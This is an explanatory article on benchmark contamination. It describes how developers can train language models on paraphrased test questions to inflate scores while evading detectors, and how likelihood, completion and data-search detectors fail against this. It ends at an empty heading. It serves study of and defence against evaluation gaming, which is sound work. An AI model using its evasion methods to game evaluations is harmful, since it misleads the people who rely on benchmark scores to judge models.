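# Evasive benchmark contamination: training on paraphrased test questions and the limits of contamination detectors

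## What benchmark contamination is and how it is detected

Benchmark contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions, or close equivalents, in a language model's training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that companies and researchers use to score and compare models. GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software, and the model must write a fix for each one that passes hidden tests. A benchmark score is meant to measure a broader skill, such as arithmetic or programming, but it stops doing so if the model trained on the questions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares contamination to showing students the problems and solutions before an exam.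 The students may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who saw nothing.

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web (pretraining). They then train it on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection (fine-tuning). This collection often consists of example questions with answers, in which case the stage is called supervised fine-tuning. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its own answers are correct. Benchmark questions can enter the training data at any of these stages.

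Test questions often get into training data by accident. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) note in *Time Travel in LLMs* that a developer can fairly easily keep out a benchmark's official file, but that the copies scattered over the web are nearly impossible to control. SWE-bench Verified had this problem from the start, because its problems come from public code that many developers train on. Reworded questions can also get in when a developer trains on users' conversations that contain variants of benchmark questions, or on text from another model that had trained on them, as Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) note in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, a survey of 50 papers.

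Developers also have reasons to contaminate training data on purpose. Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024) estimate in *How Much are LLMs Contaminated?* that a few percentage points on a popular benchmark could be worth tens of millions of dollars in business and fundraising. Public leaderboards add to the pressure. When Yann LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, The Decoder reported his admission that Llama 4's published results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This differs from training on the test, but the incentive is the same.

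### One question or a whole benchmark

*Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formal definitions. Let $D$ be the training data and $B$ the benchmark. The data is contaminated with a single question $x$ if $x \in D$. It is contaminated with the benchmark if $B \cap D \neq \emptyset$, so one leaked question is enough. A developer who knows which questions leaked can drop them and report a score on the rest. Finding only that the benchmark is contaminated shows that the score is not comparable with a clean model's, but not how many questions leaked or how much they affected the score.

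Read literally, $x \in D$ misses a paraphrase. Dekoninck and colleagues get round this by counting alterations of the data as part of training. The survey by Fu and colleagues does it more explicitly, with a function $b(x, x')$ that equals 1 when two texts count as the same question and 0 otherwise. A model $M$ with training data $D_M$ is then contaminated with $x$ if

$$\exists\, x' \in D_M \ \text{such that} \ b(x, x') = 1.$$

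Everything now hangs on the choice of $b$. If only identical strings count, the definition covers what *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) terms exact contamination. If $b$ also accepts a rewording that keeps the problem and its solution, paraphrases count too. A question is "seen", on this broader reading, if the training data held it in any wording, and "unseen" otherwise. Evasive contamination is contamination with paraphrased or otherwise altered questions, which detectors tend to miss, whether or not anybody meant to evade them. (A rival definition looks at the effect on scores and ignores what the training data held.)

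### Four kinds of developer

Dekoninck and colleagues classify developers by how they handle benchmark questions. A *proactive* developer does enough to keep them out of the training data. OpenAI tried to do this for GPT-3 by removing training text that overlapped with test sets, and Google's PaLM team filtered out documents containing a canary string, a unique marker that one benchmark's creators had attached to their questions. An *honest-but-negligent* developer doesn't add test questions on purpose but does too little to keep them out. An *openly malicious* developer trains on the questions to raise the score, without trying to hide it. An *evasively malicious* developer also trains on the questions to raise the score, but alters the data or the training so that detectors find nothing.

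Dekoninck and colleagues reviewed published descriptions of models, found that most mentioned no active decontamination, and judged most developers to be negligent. Some developers now report on decontamination; Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on it. In 2024, developers more commonly looked for overlap after training and reported a separate score on the questions that seemed clean. Outsiders could rarely repeat this check because developers published neither their training data nor the list of questions they had set aside.

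A negligent developer whose web crawl happened to include paraphrased test questions may end up with much the same model as an evasive developer who commissioned the paraphrases. The distinction between negligence and evasion matters more for the design of detectors, because most of their inventors had negligence in mind. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) expect their test to catch "benign" contamination, in which test sets slip past a filter. They point out that a determined adversary could hide an encrypted copy of a test set in a model's weights, where it would be nearly impossible to find.

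### What the tester can see

Detectors also differ in how much of the model they need. Dekoninck and colleagues distinguish four levels of access.

| Access | What the tester gets | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's outputs | Anyone who can use the model |
| Grey-box | Also the probabilities of tokens | Users of downloadable models and of some commercial interfaces |
| White-box | Also the weights | Users of downloadable models |
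| Oracle | Also the training data | The developer, and outsiders in the few cases where the data is public |

Papers use these labels differently. Oren and colleagues call a setting "black box" when the tester can obtain token probabilities, but the table lists that setting under grey-box access.

Outside testers can see little beyond the outputs of the strongest commercial models. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) observe in *Uncovering the Tells* that most detectors need token probabilities, but companies serve these models through interfaces that reveal few or none. Access to training data is even rarer. When Fu and colleagues checked the ten leading models on one public leaderboard in October 2024, none of the developers had fully disclosed their training data.

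### The signals that detectors read

Most detectors work with probability. Since training makes the tokens of the training text more probable, a text with unusually high probability may have been part of the training. For a text $x$ of $N$ tokens, the average log-likelihood is

$$\ell(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $x_i$ after reading the tokens before it. The loss is the same quantity with the sign reversed. The simplest likelihood test, the loss test, flags a text when its loss falls below some threshold.

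Averaging over all tokens dilutes the signal, because most words in a sentence are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on it. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, therefore proposed a test named Min-K%, which looks only at the least probable tokens. Their hypothesis is that an unseen text usually contains a few surprising words, and that a seen text contains fewer. If $S_k$ is the set of the $k$% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, then

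$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{i \in S_k} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

In trials, Min-K% worked best with $k = 20$. For example, a text of four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.01 has an average log-likelihood of −1.41. With $k = 25$, Min-K% uses only the least likely token and gives −4.61. If training on the text raises that token's probability to 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged, the average rises by 0.75 and the Min-K% score by 3.0. A later variant, Min-K%++, normalises each token's log-probability before averaging, as described in *Gap-K%* (2026).

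Both tests have trouble with text that is easy to predict. Any competent model assigns a stock phrase high probability, whether or not it was trained on the page in question, while an odd sentence may stay improbable even after training. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) points out that tests of this kind cannot reliably tell an easy unseen text from a hard seen one if they use a single threshold for all texts.

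The remedy is to ask how probable the text ought to be, and for that the tester needs a reference model, one presumed clean. The most careful version is the likelihood-ratio test of Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, which they developed on image classifiers. They train many models on random portions of the data, some with the example $x$ and some without it, and record the loss on $x$ in each group. The test then compares how well the suspect model's loss fits the two groups:

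$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\text{loss on } x \mid \text{trained with } x)}{p(\text{loss on } x \mid \text{trained without } x)}.$$

Doing this for a large language model is too expensive, so testers instead compare the model's loss on a text with a smaller model's loss from the same family, with its own loss on the text in lower case, or with the text's size after ordinary file compression. Dekoninck and colleagues object that a comparable model known to be clean often does not exist. Leaving out the reference model does not fully solve the problem, because testers still have to choose a threshold, which is hard without knowing how clean models score.

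Another way to get a baseline is to alter the text and keep the model the same. The neighbourhood test replaces words with synonyms and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the original and the altered versions. If the model memorised the original, the original should have a markedly higher probability. Fu and colleagues point out that this may also happen because the synonyms are rarer words. Related tests change the numbers in a mathematics problem or the order of the answer options and check whether the model's score drops, which doesn't require token probabilities.

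Completion tests need only the model's outputs. The tester supplies the beginning of a benchmark item and checks whether the model continues it word for word. Golchin and Surdeanu prompt the model twice, once with the benchmark's name and once without. In one example from WNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the first sentence describes a dog chasing a cat up a tree. When the prompt named WNLI, GPT-4 completed the pair with the original second sentence, "The cat waited at the top." Without the name, it wrote a different sentence that made equal sense. To judge a whole benchmark, they sample ten items and either test whether overlap with the originals is significantly greater when the name is present or look for at least one exact or two near-exact copies. A related method samples many answers to the same question and measures how much they vary, on the theory that memorised answers are nearly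 identical. It can give false positives on multiple-choice questions, where answers vary little anyway.

Lau and colleagues use a subtler sign of memorisation that also requires only the model's outputs. They have the model predict the next token at 16 chosen positions in a text, first with only the preceding text and then with extracts from three similar documents placed in front. The extracts mostly turn wrong predictions into right ones when the text is new to the model, but more often disrupt predictions that were already right when the model has memorised the text.

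Some tests ignore the questions' content and look for traces of how the benchmark was packaged. The benchmark's name, in the method of Golchin and Surdeanu, is one such trace. The order of the questions is another. If the order carries no meaning, a clean model should on average give the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues compute the probability of the whole file in its published order and in $m$ random orders. They then take

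$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled orders at least as probable as the published one}}{m + 1}.$$

With 99 shuffles, none of them as probable as the published order, $\hat p$ is 0.01. A faster version cuts the file into segments and tests whether the published order is more probable than shuffled orders on average. Unlike the tests described above, this method has a mathematical limit on false alarms. But it catches only models that learned the order, so it doesn't work if the developer shuffled the questions before training, as many do routinely.

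A tester who has the training data can search it for the test questions. Developers have mostly looked for shared runs of words (n-grams), using rules that Ravaut and colleagues list. For GPT-2, developers measured the share of a test set's eight-word runs that also occurred in the training data. For GPT-3, a single shared run of 13 words was enough to mark a question. PaLM's developers required 70% of a question's eight-word runs to match, and for GPT-4, OpenAI looked for any of three random 50-character stretches of a question. A thorough rewording evades all of these rules. Testers can detect rewording better by converting each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looking for close neighbours, or by asking a language model whether two texts pose the same problem.

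### Measuring a detector's accuracy

Most detectors produce a score, and the tester flags everything beyond a threshold. A more lenient threshold catches more of the questions the model saw in training but also wrongly flags more of those it didn't. To compare detectors fairly, researchers run them on models whose training data is known and report one of two measures.

The true positive rate at 1% false positives is the share of seen questions a detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen questions. With 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen questions, the threshold is set so that 10 unseen questions score above it. If 200 seen questions also score above it, the rate is 20%. If only 10 do, the rate is 1%, which is what random flagging would achieve.

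AUROC, often shortened to AUC, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen seen question gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unseen one. If two seen questions score 0.9 and 0.4, and two unseen ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the seen question scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 75%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

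AUROC and the true positive rate at a low false positive rate can disagree widely. Suppose a detector identifies 5% of seen questions with certainty and scores the rest at random, along with all unseen questions. Its AUROC is 52.5%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, yet at a 1% false positive rate it catches about 6% of seen questions, six times the rate of guessing. A detector can also look better on average than it is at identifying seen examples. Carlini and colleagues describe a loss test on an image classifier that was right 60% of the time overall, because it was good at recognising unseen examples, but only 48% of the time on the examples it marked most confidently as seen. They therefore argue for reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which seems right for accusations of cheating. Even a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags about ten questions in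 a clean benchmark of 1,000, so a handful of flags doesn't show that the benchmark as a whole is contaminated.

Either number also depends on where the seen and unseen texts came from. Shi and colleagues took their seen texts from old Wikipedia pages and their unseen texts from pages about events after the start of 2023. A detector might separate these by date rather than by detecting memorisation. Fu and colleagues drew both groups from the same source and got results close to guessing on pretraining data. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, a useful audit should record which texts the tester used to calibrate the detector, the access assumed, and an analysis of false positives.

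### The trace of exact wording

Nearly all of these methods assume that the model was trained on the benchmark's own wording. Dekoninck and colleagues reviewed 23 earlier works on detection and classified 21 as relying on verbatim or almost verbatim text. The two exceptions were the search that uses a language model as judge, and Min-K%, which Shi and colleagues had also tried on paraphrased Wikipedia passages. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trace the assumption to a belief that contamination is mainly memorisation.

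The assumption is reasonable for a question copied word for word, since training raises the probability of exactly those tokens. Training on a paraphrase raises the probability of the paraphrase's tokens instead. A paraphrase may well replace the unusual words that Min-K% depends on, and those words can remain about as improbable in the original question as they were before training, even though the model has trained on the solution.

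## Fine-tuning experiments: paraphrased test questions against tests that query the model

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that a model can learn a benchmark from paraphrases. They had a language model reword the questions of three test sets, then trained Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, on the reworded questions. The 13-billion-parameter version rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short coding tasks, a programming version of Llama 2 rose from 36.0% to 81.1%, compared with 67.0% for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

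Training on translations helped less. After training on Chinese versions of the MMLU questions, the same model reached 80.9%. The programming model reached only 48.2% on HumanEval when its training solutions were written in C rather than Python, the language of the test.

These scores are probably close to the highest that training on paraphrases can produce, because the team trained on the whole test set many times. With no questions held back, the experiment couldn't show whether the models also improved on unseen ones. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the original models' prompts each included five worked examples and the retrained models' prompts included none. The detection experiments covered searches of the training data, so they didn't show whether a tester who could only query the model would notice anything.

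### Evasive Augmentation Learning

In February 2024, Dekoninck and colleagues studied fine-tuning on reworded test questions to escape detection, which they named Evasive Augmentation Learning. They worked mainly with Microsoft's small model Phi-2 and repeated the experiments on OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. They used questions from GSM8K, seven MMLU subjects, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice school science).

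The researchers mixed a random half of each benchmark into a general collection of instructions and answers. In one condition the questions kept their original wording, and in the other GPT-4 had reworded both the questions and the answers. Each question appeared either once or five times, and benchmark material never made up more than about a tenth of the training data. For an uncontaminated baseline, they trained a model on the general collection alone. Holding out the other half of each benchmark let them measure gains on seen and unseen questions separately.

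The table gives Phi-2's accuracy on seen questions with five copies of each. The last column gives the percentage-point gain from paraphrases on the unseen half.

| Benchmark | Clean model | Trained on original wording | Trained on paraphrases | Gain on unseen questions (paraphrases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25.3% | 60.3% | 46.0% | 11.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 91.4% | 60.1% | 1.4 |
| MMLU (part) | 44.7% | 91.7% | 55.9% | 2.2 |
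| ARC-Challenge | 58.6% | 99.5% | 70.4% | 10.0 |
| Average | 43.1% | 85.7% | 58.1% | 6.2 |

With five copies, training on the original wording raised the average score on seen questions by 43 points, and training on paraphrases raised it by 15. With one copy, the gains were 22 and 10 points. Paraphrasing therefore kept roughly a third of the gain at five copies and somewhat more at one. The share differed a lot between benchmarks, with paraphrasing keeping 21 of 35 points on GSM8K but only 11 of 47 on MMLU. The scoring method may explain part of the difference. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the team took the option most similar to the model's written answer as its choice, which favours a model that has learned the options word for word.

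The gain on unseen questions averaged 6 points, so some of what the model learned was not tied to particular questions. On ARC-Challenge, such learning accounts for nearly the whole gain. Training on the original wording raised scores on unseen questions even more, by an average of 11 points. If developers drop the questions they know to have leaked and report a score on the rest, that score is therefore still inflated.

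### What the detectors caught

Dekoninck and colleagues ran four likelihood tests on these models: the loss test, Min-K%, a comparison with the same text in lower case, and a comparison with a clean reference model. The loss test did best on the original wording, catching 21.2% of the questions that Phi-2 had seen five times, at 1% false positives. Min-K% caught 20.3%. On paraphrases, the loss test caught 1.2% and Min-K% caught 1.0%, while random flagging would catch 1%. The comparison with a reference model was the weakest of the four on the original wording, at 4.7%, but the best on paraphrases, at 1.6%. A simple test that needs only the model's outputs, and measures how closely its answer matches the benchmark's printed answer, caught 5.6% on the original wording and 0.8% on paraphrases.

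The other two models gave much the same picture. The table shows the results with five copies.

| Model | Gain on seen questions, original wording | Gain on seen questions, paraphrases | Loss test, original wording | Loss test, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 43 points | 15 points | 21.2% | 1.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51 points | 6 points | 40.6% | 1.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 54 points | 15 points | 27.3% | 1.5% |

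Contamination was easiest to detect in GPT-2 XL, which also gained least from training on paraphrases, with most of its gain coming from TruthfulQA. The team attributes this to limited capacity, since the model could memorise text but was poor at applying an answer to a new wording. Mistral 7B was much better at this on arithmetic, where training on paraphrases raised its GSM8K score from 9.1% to 48.7%. The comparison with a reference model again did slightly better than the other tests, detecting 2.8% of the seen questions on GPT-2 XL and 2.2% on Mistral 7B.

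The team also tried a test similar to the neighbourhood test, but applied to a whole benchmark at once. It measures the share of each question's rewrites to which the model assigns a lower probability than the original, and its inventor set the contamination threshold at 0.85. On GSM8K, clean Phi-2 scored 0.55. Training on five copies of the original questions raised the score to 0.99, but training on five copies of paraphrases lowered it to 0.37. On TruthfulQA, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.80 with the original wording, which a lower threshold would have caught, and stayed at 0.41 with paraphrases. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, Phi-2's scores were very low regardless of its training data.

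The same threshold also gives false alarms. Clean Mistral 7B scored 0.89 on GSM8K, so a tester using the recommended cut-off would have accused a model that had not trained on the questions in this experiment. (Whether Mistral's own pretraining data contained some of them is another matter, which the experiment could not settle.)

### Why the wording stays improbable while the model learns the answer

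An invented example shows how training on a paraphrased question can raise the score without leaving a trace that a likelihood test can find. Suppose a benchmark asks: "A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 30. How many are left?" A developer trains on a paraphrase: "Six boards hold eight buns apiece. Customers buy thirty. What number remains?" The answer to both is 18. The table gives made-up probabilities for three words of the benchmark's question and for its correct answer.

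| Token | Before training | After training on the original | After training on the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| "baker" | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| "trays" | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| "rolls" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Average log-likelihood of the three words | −3.30 | −1.07 | −3.18 |
| Answer "18" | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Training on the original question raises the average log-likelihood by 2.2, which a likelihood test could plausibly detect. Training on the paraphrase raises it by 0.12, far less than the differences among clean questions. But training on the paraphrase still raises the probability of the right answer from 0.30 to 0.80, because a model processes texts with the same meaning in similar ways, so what it learns from one partly applies to the other. A tester can't treat the high probability of "18" as evidence of contamination either, because a clean model that is good at arithmetic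 would also assign it.

Fine-tuning of this kind hides the question further because, as Dekoninck and colleagues point out, it trains the model only to produce the answer when given the question. The model gets no direct training on the question's own words, even when they are unaltered. Most of the trace must therefore be in the wording of the answers, which GPT-4 had also changed.

Measurements by Fu and colleagues fit this account. They tested a medical language model on examples from its own fine-tuning data. On one dataset, the AUROC was 62.5% when they computed the loss over the first 50 tokens of each example and 99.4% when they used the first 200. They attribute the difference to the opening tokens, which serve as the prompt and the model does not learn to predict.

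The detector that compares a question with its rewrites fails for a related reason. A model trained on a paraphrase was trained on neither the benchmark's own wording nor the detector's rewrites, so the original wording should not stand out from them.

### Testing the model on a reworded benchmark

If contaminated models depend on exact wording, a tester could reword the benchmark and use the new score. *CLEAN-EVAL* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method for this that paraphrases each question and also translates it into other languages and back. A language model discards versions whose meaning has changed, and the method keeps the remaining version that least resembles the original.

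Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method substantially restores a contaminated model's true score, but their results vary by task. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on the test questions of various language tasks. On one task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, the contaminated model scored 99% on the original test and 81% on the reworded version. A model trained on other questions from the same dataset scored 84%, so the method came close to restoring the true score. On a news classification task, the contaminated model scored 54% on the original test and 51% on the reworded version, while the comparison model scored 32%, so rewording removed only about 3 of the 22 excess points.

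Dekoninck and colleagues tried a version of CleanEval on their own models. The table gives Phi-2's average accuracy on seen questions with five copies.

| Training | Original benchmark | Reworded benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| Benchmark in original wording | 85.7% | 76.6% |
| Paraphrases | 58.1% | 58.3% |

The model trained on the original wording lost nine points when the wording changed, which would give a tester some reason to suspect it. The model trained on paraphrases lost no points and kept its lead of about 15 points over the clean model. A tester who only compared its scores on the two wordings would take it for clean.

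The team tested only an approximation of CleanEval, using paraphrases by GPT-4 alone, because the published description left out details such as which languages to translate through. GPT-4 had also written the training paraphrases, so the two sets might resemble each other. The team thinks any resemblance made no difference, because the contaminated model's advantage over the clean one was no larger on the reworded test than on the original.

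CleanEval also does little against contamination that nobody tried to hide. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, contaminated ten models of 3 to 34 billion parameters with unaltered questions from five benchmarks and then tried 20 ways of updating the benchmarks. For each updated benchmark they computed its *resistance*, the share of questions on which contamination did not change whether the model answered correctly. If $r_i$ is 1 when the clean model gets updated question $i$ right and 0 otherwise, and $r'_i$ is the same for the contaminated model, then

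$$\text{resistance} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |r_i - r'_i|.$$

Under heavy contamination, CleanEval raised resistance substantially only on RepliQA, a set of questions about fictional entities, where it went from 0.597 with the questions unchanged to 0.731. The gains were small on TruthfulQA (0.687 to 0.690), MMLU (0.852 to 0.861), GSM8K (0.737 to 0.752) and ARC-Challenge (0.870 to 0.898). Updates that changed what a question asked gave much higher resistance. One reached 0.976 on ARC-Challenge, but clean models' answers then switched between right and wrong on about a quarter of the questions. An update like that produces a different test, and someone has to check its new answers.

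### Detectors without any evasion

The loss test detected few of the contaminated questions even before they were paraphrased. When the model was trained on each question five times, the test caught 21% in their original wording and 1% after paraphrasing. With one copy, which is closer to an accidental leak, it caught only 6.7% before paraphrasing and 1.3% after.

Fu and colleagues also found likelihood tests unreliable on unaltered text. Average AUROCs were between 49% and 53% on pretraining data from two families of open models, and between 52% and 74% on fine-tuning data, depending on the dataset. The tests can work very well, as the 99.4% on medical text shows, but a tester who doesn't know the training data has no easy way to tell when they will.

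Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024), in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, on known shares of six benchmarks, from a quarter to the whole. They kept the wording of the questions but replaced the published answers with the model's own step-by-step solutions, a common practice in fine-tuning. None of the five detectors they applied gave results that followed the known share of contamination. After the model was trained on all of the MMLU test questions, Golchin and Surdeanu's completion test found no exact or near copies, and the test for the order of questions gave a *p*-value of 0.81.

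The Min-K% values in this experiment fell for every benchmark, which Samuel and colleagues call surprising. But log-probabilities are negative and the values are printed as positive numbers, so the fall probably means that the text became more probable, as one would expect. It became more probable whether or not the model had seen it. ARC-Challenge comes in two parts, and half of one part went into training. The value fell by 1.78 on that part and by 1.73 on the part that stayed out. For GSM8K, with a quarter of one part in training, the falls were 1.75 and 1.65. Fine-tuning had apparently made the model more familiar with this kind of text in general, which hid any effect of having seen individual questions.

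The detectors didn't agree with one another either. Across all the models in the study, the strongest rank correlation between any two detectors was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since the team ran the completion test on ten items per dataset and a reduced form of the order test on a hundred.

Newer measurements are mixed. In *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025), the loss test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 detected 2.8% and 3.4% of seen examples on two datasets and 25.6% on a third, at 1% false positives. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a better test, which concentrates on the tokens a model gets wrong. It detected 46.7% of the news texts used to fine-tune Llama 2 7B, compared with 15.8% for an earlier method. But on another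 model, its success rate was 82.6% with one fine-tuning technique and 1.5% with another, using the same data.

### A trace that paraphrases can leave

Dekoninck and colleagues did not test their method against every current detector, although they say it evades all of them. They excluded tests that rely on a benchmark's name or the order of its questions because, they argue, fine-tuning removes both anyway. They also did not try the test that measures how much a model's answers vary, which Fu and colleagues list among the methods that may still work on paraphrases.

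Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, found a case in which a likelihood test did detect paraphrases. They continued pretraining Pythia-160M, a very small open model, on general text mixed with items from SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark. They measured the gap in average loss between seen and unseen items, in standard deviations, and subtracted the same gap in a model trained without SQuAD. The remaining gap was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases, and 0.44 for copies with shuffled word order. Training on the answers alone produced no measurable gap. The order was the same in all five repetitions, but the sizes of the gaps aren't strictly comparable because the amount of training material differed between conditions.

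The contrast with Phi-2 probably comes from the type of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict every token, including those in the question, so any words that a paraphrase shares with the original become more probable.

A gap of 0.70 is still small for judging a single question. If the scores of seen and unseen questions both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, it would let a tester catch about 5% of seen questions at 1% false positives. Over many questions, however, a small gap adds up. Shihab and colleagues give a rough formula for the number of questions $m$ needed for an 80% chance of detecting contamination of the benchmark, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

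$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.486}{\alpha\, e}\right)^2.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the benchmark that the model has seen and $e$ is the gap in standard deviations. If the model has seen half of the benchmark, the tester needs about 50 questions when the gap is 0.70 and about 9,900 when rewording shrinks it to 0.05. In the team's trials, the formula typically gave only about 60% of the number needed.

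The likelihood tests on Phi-2 judged one question at a time, so the results don't rule out a weak signal spread over a whole benchmark. To use such a signal, a tester needs comparable questions that the model certainly wasn't trained on. Planning the test also requires some questions that it was trained on. A developer who paraphrases the entire benchmark leaves no questions of the first kind, and outsiders testing a closed model can rarely construct either kind.

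### Newer models

The models in the Evasive Augmentation Learning experiments were small even for early 2024, and larger ones could give different results. GPT-2 XL, the oldest and weakest of the three, gained least from paraphrases, which suggests that more capable models would gain more. But larger models also memorise training text more readily, according to several papers in the survey by Fu and colleagues, which could make contamination easier to detect.

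*Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) extends the training result to models that read images as well as text. Training LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B on paraphrased questions inflated both models' scores on the original benchmarks. A detector that changes the meaning of the test items, not only their wording, still identified the contaminated models. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) also runs the experiment in reverse, giving paraphrased tests to models whose developers disclosed training on the originals.

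### What evasion costs the developer

Evasive contamination costs little money. All the experiments by Dekoninck and colleagues took a couple of weeks on a single graphics processor. The main drawback is a smaller score gain, which on Phi-2 meant losing 28 of the 43 points that open contamination would have brought.

How much of the gain a developer loses by training on paraphrases instead of the original questions probably depends on how much it trains. After heavy training in experiments by Yang and colleagues, paraphrases brought the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 95.3% on GSM8K, close to the 100% it reached with the original questions. It is unclear whether likelihood tests would still have failed after that much training. On Phi-2, going from one copy of the paraphrases to five raised the gain from 10 to 15 points without making them any easier to detect. More copies don't always help,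 though. On TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B scored 65.0% after one copy and 55.7% after five, and Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that it had begun to memorise the paraphrases. Evading someone who can search the training data required heavier rewording, which cut Phi-2's gain from 15 points to 8.

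## Searching the training data for paraphrased test questions

A tester who can read the training data can search it for test questions directly, instead of inferring contamination from the model's behaviour. Only a few documents among millions or billions may contain a test question, and the wording may differ from the original. The number the search finds depends on how the tester defines a match.

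### Why word overlap misses a paraphrase

The usual search looks for shared runs of words. If $G_n(x)$ is the set of all runs of $n$ consecutive words in a text $x$, the search flags a training document $d$ as a copy of a test question $q$ when

$$G_n(q) \cap G_n(d) \neq \emptyset.$$

The method is fast because a program can store the benchmark's runs in an index and look up each run of the training text as it reads.

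Yang and colleagues give an example from GSM8K in which searching for shared runs of words fails. In the original question, Janet's ducks "lay 16 eggs per day". She eats three for breakfast, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each. In the paraphrase, the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day" and Janet "consumes three of them for her morning meal". The numbers, the steps and the answer ($18) are the same, but the longest runs of words the two versions share are "muffins for her friends" and "at the farmers' market", at four words each. A search for shared runs of eight words therefore misses the pair. A search for runs of four would find it, but would also match every unrelated document that contains "at the farmers' market".

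Long runs of shared words can also produce false matches. Yang and colleagues show two MMLU questions about different algebra theorems that a ten-word search matches, because both list the options "True, True", "False, False" and so on in the same order.

### Embeddings and a language model as judge

Embeddings get round the dependence on wording. If $u$ and $v$ are the embeddings of two texts, their cosine similarity is

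$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The tester flags pairs above some threshold, but no single threshold suits every subject. Questions in abstract algebra resemble one another much more than questions in sociology do. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, a threshold of 0.8 worked for algebra but missed paraphrased sociology questions, and a threshold of 0.4 would have produced many false matches in algebra.

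The LLM Decontaminator uses embeddings only to draw up a shortlist. For each test question, it picks the $k$ most similar training items, and a strong language model such as GPT-4 then judges whether each item is the same question. Comparing all of HumanEval's 164 problems with 20,000 training items would require judging about 3.3 million pairs, but with $k = 1$ the model judges only 164.

Yang and colleagues compared the methods on pairs of MMLU questions from three subjects. Half of the pairs were random, and the other half each matched a question with its altered version. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the subjects. F1 combines the share of flagged pairs that are real duplicates with the share of real duplicates that the method flags. A perfect score is 1.

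| Method | Original wording | English paraphrase | Chinese translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared run of ten words | 0.816–1 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, English model | 0.980–0.995 | 0.805–0.985 | 0–0.179 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.939–1 | 0.111–0.985 | 0.939–1 |
| LLM Decontaminator | 1 | 0.940–0.970 | 0.950–0.990 |

Random pairs are easy to reject, however, and in real use the judge sees only close neighbours. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a harder test of a similar pipeline. NVIDIA's researchers made over 10,000 altered versions of questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), using 13 kinds of alteration, from typing errors to translations and abstract restatements. They mixed these with a similar number of unrelated questions from the same fields. The judge caught 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions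 and 79.1% of the altered GPQA questions, and wrongly flagged only one unrelated question. False alarms therefore seem to be a smaller problem than misses, at least with a recent judge.

### Heavily rewritten questions

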